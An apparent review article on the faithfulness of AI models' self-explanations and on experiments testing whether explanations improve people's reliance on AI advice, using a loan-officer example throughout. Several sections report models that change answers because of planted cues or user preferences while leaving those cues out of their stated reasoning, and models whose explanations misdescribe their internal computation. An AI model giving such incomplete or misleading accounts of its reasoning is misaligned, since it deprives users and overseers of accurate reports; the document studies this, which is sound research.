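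Young gave the same kinds of cue to 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. When models switched their answers, they mentioned the cue at rates ranging from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on who or what judges whether a text mentions the cue. Three automated classifiers produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 answers, so small differences between models mean little.

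How often models mention a cue also depends on the kind of cue. The models Young tested mentioned a user's opinion in 53.9 percent of cases, but mentioned an earlier answer attributed to the model itself in only 35.5 percent. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones.

A keyword search of Young's results found mentions of the cue in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the cue's influence and then suppress it. The final answers would also leave out more simply because they are shorter. Either way, a user who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the cue.

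Many models can now search a user's email and files, where cues are less obvious than a professor's opinion. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models on contested questions, such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool call. When an answer matched the user's views, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. All 15 models stated such a decision less often with raw material than with a summary, and less often when the evidence came from a tool call than when it was in the message. The gap between message and tool call ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

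These rates probably overstate unfaithfulness. Each question had two sides, and only 43 to 58 percent of answers took the user's side, so some of them would have matched without any influence. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention tailoring is accurate. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can also give different answers and explanations to exactly the same input. A switch after a cue may therefore be a coincidence.

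Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then answer yes to the reverse question and give different reasons. Reasoning models did better than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

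### How much an explanation can leave out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. On three small models, the test classified at least 80 percent of the chains of thought as unfaithful. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning in these cases with three dots, more than 20 percent of the answers changed in many settings, and 60 percent changed in one setting, so the model had been using the reasoning. They also found that a cue can affect the answer partly through reasoning that never mentions the cue, as in the example of the branch manager's note.

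If a model's failure to mention a cue is only an omission, they argue, the model should mention the cue in some other attempt. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a close to 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The chance stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was in the metadata or was a visual marker.

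The figure for Gemma is less reassuring than it sounds, because a loan officer normally reads one explanation, not 16. If each attempt had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 attempts would do so 89 percent of the time.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every causally important factor, but not every internal step. This is a sensible standard, and a cue that switches the answer counts as important. If the manager's note turned an approval into a refusal, an explanation that covers only debt is misleading, even if its account of the debt is true. Leaving out how the model added up the applicant's debts would matter much less.

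Researchers often rely on a model's written reasoning as an account of its computation. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and 217 of them did this, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

### Editing the written reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested causal faithfulness on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need the missing steps. Having the complete reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions, compared with more than 60 percent for algebra problems.

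The table gives some of the results. The dependence score is near 0 if the model gives the same answer wherever the researchers cut off the reasoning, and it rises as cutting changes the answer more often.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic, from a civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
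| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2 percent. After the researchers changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The model was evidently using the written reasoning to reach its answer.

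Two further edits were used to check whether the reasoning helped for reasons other than its content. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no reasoning, so extra computing time alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the choice of words.

These results support the view that written reasoning is more faithful when a task requires it. The model depended most on its reasoning for algebra, where it did badly without reasoning. Larger models depended less on their reasoning in most tasks, and models also depended less on it for easier addition problems. The logic questions are a partial exception, because the model depended on its reasoning there even though the reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

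This argument only partly helps the loan officer. A model can recommend a refusal without working through many steps, so it may not need its written reasoning. Even if it does need that reasoning, this establishes only causal faithfulness, and the reasoning may still leave out the note. The answer may also not follow from the written steps. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the change. The model must have corrected the error through some computation that the reader can't see.

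### Predicting answers to similar cases

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether self-explanations are useful despite their gaps. A model receives a short profile, such as that of a possible heart patient, and gives an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then receives a similar real profile that differs in one or two facts, and predicts how the first model will answer. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes:

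gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the percentage by which explanations reduce errors, so raising accuracy from 80 to 86 percent is a gain of 30 percent. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of profiles about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 36.5 percent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

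However, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the new case wrong after seeing them. The figure was 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

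When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two profiles differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble putting their criteria into words, rather than covering up social bias.

This is the best evidence that recent models' self-explanations are informative. But the result is an average, so the loan officer can't tell whether the explanation she received is one of the misleading ones. The predictors were also language models, and people may react differently to a fluent explanation.

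#### Self-knowledge or good guessing

The advantage over other models' explanations suggests what researchers call privileged access, which a model has if its reports depend on internal states that an outside observer cannot see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger, which people can feel in themselves but only infer in others.

Correct self-reports are not enough to show that a model is introspecting. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, after writing a sentence. But a model generally reports a low temperature after being told to write a factual sentence, so it may be guessing from the text, as any reader could. People may also know themselves partly by inference. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes theories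 that people interpret their own behaviour with the same methods they use on others.

Researchers have also asked models to predict their own behaviour, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the findings as mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and concluded that it had information its behaviour alone would not provide. Song and colleagues compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

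### Comparing explanations with internal activity

A more direct test compares the model's account with measurements of what happens inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Barez and colleagues recount that the model added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying, the method taught in school.

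In another case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to an intermediate value of 0.8 that would give 4.

These measurements are incomplete too. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that understanding the results for a few dozen words takes a few hours. Researchers can use the method to catch a false account, but not to certify that an account of a long loan file is complete.

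#### Injecting a concept

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and ask the model whether it detects the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for a text in capital letters and subtracted those for a control text. The difference represents the concept "all caps". Lindsey then added this difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

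Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the models Lindsey tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time at the best setting. They reported an injection before writing anything they could have inferred it from. Lindsey calls this ability highly unreliable and warns that the models may have invented other details in their reports, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense".

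Later work found the effect in open models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8 percent of injections. After the researchers disabled the internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8 percent, but false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, the model reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding an explanation to the prompt of how a model might access its earlier internal states raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent.

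Models detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that Qwen and Llama models often noticed an injected concept but named the wrong one, frequently guessing apples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether even correct detection is introspection, since a model might react to an irregularity without representing its own state. These experiments show at most that some information about a model's internal states can reach its reports. A loan officer needs the model to identify the facts that led to a particular answer, which is harder.

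### Training models to explain themselves

Models may explain themselves badly partly because developers rarely train them to do it well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results, and its predictions were exactly right 83.4 percent of the time. A different model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 58.1 percent after the same training, and Qwen without this training reached 8.9 percent.

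The difference between the two trained models is further evidence of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cautions that such training may create a new ability for one task instead of revealing a general one. This wouldn't matter to the loan officer, as long as the ability extended to the influences in her files.

A model's explanation may omit an influence on its answer even when the model can detect that influence. Cheah and colleagues inserted words into questions and recorded whether the answer changed. In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the word "secretly" is inserted before "stays late", the answer might change to wanting to take credit, and a faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. Two small models trained on labelled examples learned to predict which insertions would change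 their answers, but their explanations still seldom mentioned those insertions.

Reinforcement learning worked better. It rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer and for leaving out one that had not. The second reward matters because a model that mentioned every cue would get a perfect score on the usual cue test. Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If an insertion changes 50 of 100 answers, and the explanations mention it in 40 of those and 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

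The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama-3.1-8B became somewhat better at mentioning a user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on opinions did not help either model with random words. A bank that trained its chatbot to mention one kind of influence would have to test separately whether it mentions a manager's note.

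## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance

An explanation may help a loan officer accept good advice that she would have rejected, or it may make bad advice more convincing. Tests on models cannot show how she will respond, so researchers give people decisions to make and vary the help they get.

### The standard experiment

Most experiments compare people who decide alone, people who also see an AI's advice, and people who see the advice with an explanation. The researchers know the right answers and make some of the advice wrong, so they can count both overreliance and underreliance. They need to compare explained advice with unexplained advice, because comparing it only with no advice wouldn't show whether the explanation helped or the advice did.

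Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 online workers for an experiment of this kind. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). In the earlier studies the researchers reviewed, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so people would have done best by always following it. The researchers therefore picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It got 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the LSAT questions right. They paid participants for correct answers, with a bonus for high scores, and told them after each answer whether it was correct.

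Everyone who got advice also saw the AI's confidence, its estimate of how likely it was to be right. Some participants saw an explanation as well. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that LIME had identified as influential. For LSAT questions, it was a short argument that a researcher had written or condensed from a textbook.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI alone was right 84 percent of the time. People were right 89 percent of the time when they saw the AI's advice and its confidence, and 88 percent when they saw an explanation of its answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

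The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

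The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

In many experiments, people answer once before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, which shows whether the advice changed their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. It lets researchers measure appropriate reliance in two ways: how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong.

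Suppose a loan officer and an AI each get 70 of 100 yes/no cases right. Both are right in 50 cases and both are wrong in 10. They disagree in the other 40, and each is right in 20 of those. The officer reconsiders only when the AI disagrees with her. The table compares unexplained advice with two imaginary explanations, one that is merely persuasive and one that helps her tell good advice from bad.

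| | Advice alone | Persuasive explanation | Helpful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (20 cases) | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | 8 | 14 | 4 |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| Correct final answers | 70 | 70 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises agreement by 12 cases but leaves accuracy at 70, because the officer corrects six more of her own errors and adopts six more of the AI's errors. The helpful explanation raises accuracy to 80 and hardly changes agreement. A researcher who measured only agreement would wrongly choose the persuasive explanation. Accuracy can also mislead when the AI is better at the task than the person, as in the earlier example of an AI that is right in 80 of 100 cases.

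Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found a pattern close to the persuasive one in part of their data. They analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted which university students would drop out, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who got a written explanation switched to the AI's answer in 77 percent of disagreements when it was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. For those with experience of AI, the figures were 51 and 37 percent. These subgroup figures are descriptive, and Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions.

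### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different tasks, it usually expresses each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers. People given AI advice with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no AI, but only 0.09 better (95 percent interval 0.01 to 0.16) than people given AI advice alone. In the beer experiment, where accuracy had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would mean roughly one more correct answer in every 220 reviews.

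Even that gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, for example, whether its researchers had assigned participants at random and whether they might have reported results selectively. The gain over unexplained advice was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias and 0.05 in studies at low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

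When Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed at about 0.10 and most of the variation between studies disappeared. This suggests that explanations usually make little difference to accuracy, rather than helping greatly in some studies and doing great harm in others. But the meta-analysis pools overall accuracy, so it cannot show whether explanations help with correct advice and hurt with wrong advice in the same study. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had similarly found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's predictions in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, which covered nine articles.

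In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) compared people working with an AI to people alone and, as a stricter test, to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, the combination was 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the two. Explanations did not significantly change either result.

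Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People alone recognised birds with 81 percent accuracy, and with the AI they reached 90 percent. They spotted fake hotel reviews with only 55 percent accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69 percent, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

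The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the newer experiments, and included 420 papers. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

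### Feedback on outcomes

Perhaps explanations fail in experiments because participants never find out which explanations came with good advice. To test this idea, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the right answer after each decision). Only 10 of the 74 papers included outcome feedback.

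With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

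The data are too weak to support that conclusion. None of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other study characteristics, one at a time, and the direction of the results stayed the same. But only 24 of the 370 results came from conditions with both explanations and feedback. The figures also compare the person and AI together with whichever did better alone, not with a person given unexplained advice. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

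Two experiments outside this set assigned both feedback and explanations at random. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021) asked 1,511 people how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They first predicted alone, then revised their predictions after seeing those of an AI that was right about 79 percent of the time. Some got no explanation, some got a SHAP chart of the model as a whole, and some got a LIME chart for the particular couple. Three of the six groups also learned after each revised prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date.

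Ahn and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 30 percent, sees the AI predict 70 and settles on 50 has given the AI's prediction a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised the average weight in both experiments but significantly improved the accuracy of predictions in only one. Neither kind of explanation reliably raised the weight or improved accuracy, and explanations worked no better with feedback than without it.

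This is the most direct evidence on Berger and colleagues' idea, and it does not support the idea. However, it comes from a single task, and ten scored couples may be too few for people to learn when the explanations are useful. Feedback also made participants more likely to go beyond the AI's prediction (21 percent of responses, compared with 8 percent without feedback) and to move away from it (7 percent, compared with 3 percent).

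### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a different reason for the disappointing results. They argue that people decide whether checking the AI is worth the effort, and that checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check a written explanation of the AI's answer to a question about a passage, a participant has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question.

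Suppose, for example, that an AI gives the wrong exit for 20 percent of mazes, and each wrong answer costs a participant £1. Checking every answer would save her 20p per maze on average. If she values the effort of solving a hard maze at 30p, she will do better to follow the AI blindly. An explanation that she can check with 10p worth of effort makes checking worthwhile. If an easy maze takes 10p worth of effort to solve, the same explanation makes no difference, because she would have checked anyway. If a wrong answer cost £2, checking would save her 40p on average, so she would solve even the hard maze herself.

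Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI.

- In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In hard mazes, explanations reduced overreliance.
- Two studies varied how hard the explanation was to understand. Easier explanations reduced overreliance more.
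- A larger payment for correct answers also reduced overreliance.
- In the last study, people put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

These experiments are good evidence that an explanation can reduce overreliance when it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task. Mazes are unusually well suited to checking, because anyone who traces a route to the end knows for certain whether it works.

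Many decisions don't allow such a check. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and choose the subject's profession from a list of five. An AI suggested an answer, and about half the participants also saw which words LIME identified as most influential. The researchers measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI. All the biographies took similar effort to read, but in the hard ones several professions were plausible.

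Explanations reduced agreement with wrong advice on the easy biographies. The benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people with explanations agreed with wrong advice slightly more often than people without them. This seems to be the opposite of the maze result because "hard" meant different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes more effort to solve, while a hard biography remains uncertain however long somebody studies it. In both experiments, explanations helped when people could use them to confirm an answer.

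The biography result is less certain than the maze result. It is based on 14 wrong predictions, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups when they tested the easy, medium and hard biographies separately. Even on easy biographies, participants who saw explanations agreed with the wrong answer more often than people who had no AI.

Lending is more like the biographies than the mazes, because the loan officer can't confirm that an applicant will repay, however carefully she studies an explanation. But she can easily check some parts of the explanation, such as whether the debt it mentions is in the file.

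#### How closely people read explanations

An explanation can help people check an AI's suggestion only if they read it. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of their explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that went against both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of the participants shown this explanation, 87 percent did not follow the instruction. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. The AI had also agreed with every participant's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

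Participants took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 45 percent of cases. Spillner and colleagues think people look for new information in an explanation when the AI's suggestion surprises them. This is a sensible use of time, and it fits the idea that people consider how much effort checking takes. But it means an explanation is unlikely to reveal an error that both the person and the AI have made.

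### Clinicians with a biased model

Most of these participants had no expertise in the task, and mistakes had few consequences for them. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used novices. Professionals might benefit more from an explanation because they can recognize a good reason.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from an ordinary model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that favoured pneumonia whenever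 the patient was 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps with the predictions.

| Help | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73 percent. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11 points. Heatmaps recovered about 2 of those points, but this difference was not significant. Its 95 percent interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI, which counts against relying on heatmaps as a safeguard. The clinicians were judging written cases and might have taken more care in a real hospital.

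Besides informing people, an explanation may also change how they feel about the AI. Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, gave 200 people an AI's help with classifying prices and showed some of them feature attributions. The attributions directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI. But they also raised people's trust in the AI's competence and led them to assign it more responsibility for the decision, and both changes were associated with more harmful reliance. The experiment varied only the explanations, so it provides weaker evidence that trust and assigned responsibility increased harmful reliance. If they did, these opposing effects would help explain why studies that measure only the total effect so often find none.

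### Explanations written by language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which seems especially persuasive. Spillner and colleagues showed different groups feature attributions as highlighting, a bar chart or written text. Compared with no explanation, the text multiplied the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer by 6.5, though by much less for people with experience of AI. The chart multiplied the odds by 4.9, and highlighting had no significant effect. All three formats contained the same kind of information, so the text's advantage probably came from its form.

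Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read a language model's usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of its answers. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

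The 2026 meta-analysis found that people improved more over their unaided performance in experiments where generative AI provided an explanation than in other experiments. This does not show that the explanations caused the larger improvement, because the comparison is with people who had no AI, and the experiments with explanations may have differed in their tasks or models. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory. They tested many characteristics of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, which makes chance findings more likely.

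Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, isolated the effect of explanations in an experiment with 308 people, who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer made people rely on it more, whether the answer was correct or not. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Both give readers a way to check an answer they can't judge directly. A loan officer, for example, can look up the policy that a chatbot cites, or notice that the chatbot gives two different figures for the same debt.

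## Experiments on scope and timing: one decision or the whole model, on request or in advance

A bank can print the main reasons beside every recommendation its AI makes, let the loan officer click to see them, or show her how the whole model works before her first case. Most experiments on reliance tested only automatic explanations of single decisions, and found that on average they add little to unexplained advice. Fewer experiments varied how much of the model an explanation covers or when people see it.

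### Who asked expert systems for explanations

Researchers had studied explanations on request for two decades when Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the work in 1999. People stopped asking for explanations if it took too much effort, so Gregor and Benbasat recommended that systems give them automatically where this wouldn't get in the way, and provide links to them otherwise. They also preferred explanations that fit the case at hand to generic ones. They expected well-justified explanations to make people trust and accept the system's conclusions more, which helps only when those conclusions are right.

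Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, suggested that whether people ask for an explanation might depend on their expertise, the type of explanation on offer and how far they agree with the system. Expertise mattered when 146 insolvency professionals used an expert system for a complex judgement. The system offered general explanations while they entered the facts, and explanations of its recommendation afterwards. Novices used more of the general explanations, while experts used more of the explanations of the recommendation.

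Professionals who could open explanations were more likely to follow the recommendation. Experts who opened more explanations of the recommendation also agreed with it more often. But experts chose how many to open, so those who opened more may have differed in other ways. Agreeing with the recommendation doesn't show that they decided well.

### Advice and reasons on request

Later researchers thought that making people ask might lead them to think about the case first. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several "cognitive forcing" methods meant to encourage this. People had to wait for the AI's suggestion, decide whether they wanted to see it, or give their own answer before it appeared. These methods reduced overreliance more than explanations shown straight away. They seemed to work best for people with a high need for cognition, a stable tendency to enjoy effortful thinking.

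*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared advice on request with advice that was always visible. In the first experiment, 80 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI judged 92.5 percent of the 160 pairs correctly. For half the pairs, its answer was on the screen from the start. For the other half, participants could press a key to see it, and they pressed it for 26.5 percent of those pairs.

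Overall accuracy was about the same whether people had to ask for the AI's advice or saw it without asking. When the AI was right, people who had to ask did slightly worse, because they often went without advice that would have corrected them. When it was wrong, they did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. People who asked for the advice also followed it more than people who saw it without asking.

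The second experiment is closer to explanation on request. Its 77 participants always saw the AI's verdict, but their access to a similarity score for the two faces varied. The score gives a simple reason for the verdict, since the AI calls any pair above 60 percent a match. When participants had to ask for the score, they did so in 12.6 percent of cases, and again their overall accuracy did not change significantly. This time, however, they agreed with the AI less after asking. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for advice when they are undecided, and for a score when they already doubt the advice.

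Kokje and colleagues conclude that scores on request reduce overreliance, but their evidence is weak. Participants who asked for a score were not significantly more accurate when the AI was wrong, and they rejected more correct advice. The AI was wrong about only 12 of the 160 pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Participants also asked for scores on the pairs they found doubtful, and that doubt may have lowered their agreement with the AI whether or not they saw a score.

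Participants asked for the score more often when the AI was wrong (19.9 percent of cases) than when it was right (12 percent). A bank could therefore use a loan officer's requests as a rough sign of which recommendations need a second look. But participants didn't ask for the score in about 80 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong, and an explanation shown only on request can't help correct those errors.

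### Dashboards and chats

He et al. tested whether people rely on AI more appropriately when they can choose among several explanations. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about seven of them. One group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore the five explanation methods through the dashboard, the chat with fixed questions, the GPT-4 chat, or another chat that steered them towards the three facts they had based their own first decision on.

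The table gives each group's averages. The first two columns of percentages cover cases in which the participant and the AI disagreed at first.

| Help with the advice | Switched when the AI was right | Kept their answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with fixed questions | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
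| Chat about the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

All four kinds of access to explanations made people much more likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. This happened significantly more often with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard. Only the chat with fixed questions significantly increased how often people accepted a correction. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and the groups did not differ significantly in final accuracy.

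The GPT-4 group spent the most time and seems to have learned the least about the model. He and colleagues compared the three facts that participants called most important with the model's SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do. Their results fit this idea, but they did not test it separately.

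The experiment does not isolate the effect of asking for explanations, because nobody saw the same five explanations automatically and chat users had to view at least two before they could finish. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 chat as a follow-up outside their registered plan. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that explanations help more when people can choose which ones to see.

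The type of explanation on request may not matter much either. *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four types for people screening job applicants: local explanations, statistics about the training data, a combination of local and global explanations of the model, and a mix of data and explanations of the model. The four did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy or overreliance, whether people had a high or low need for cognition.

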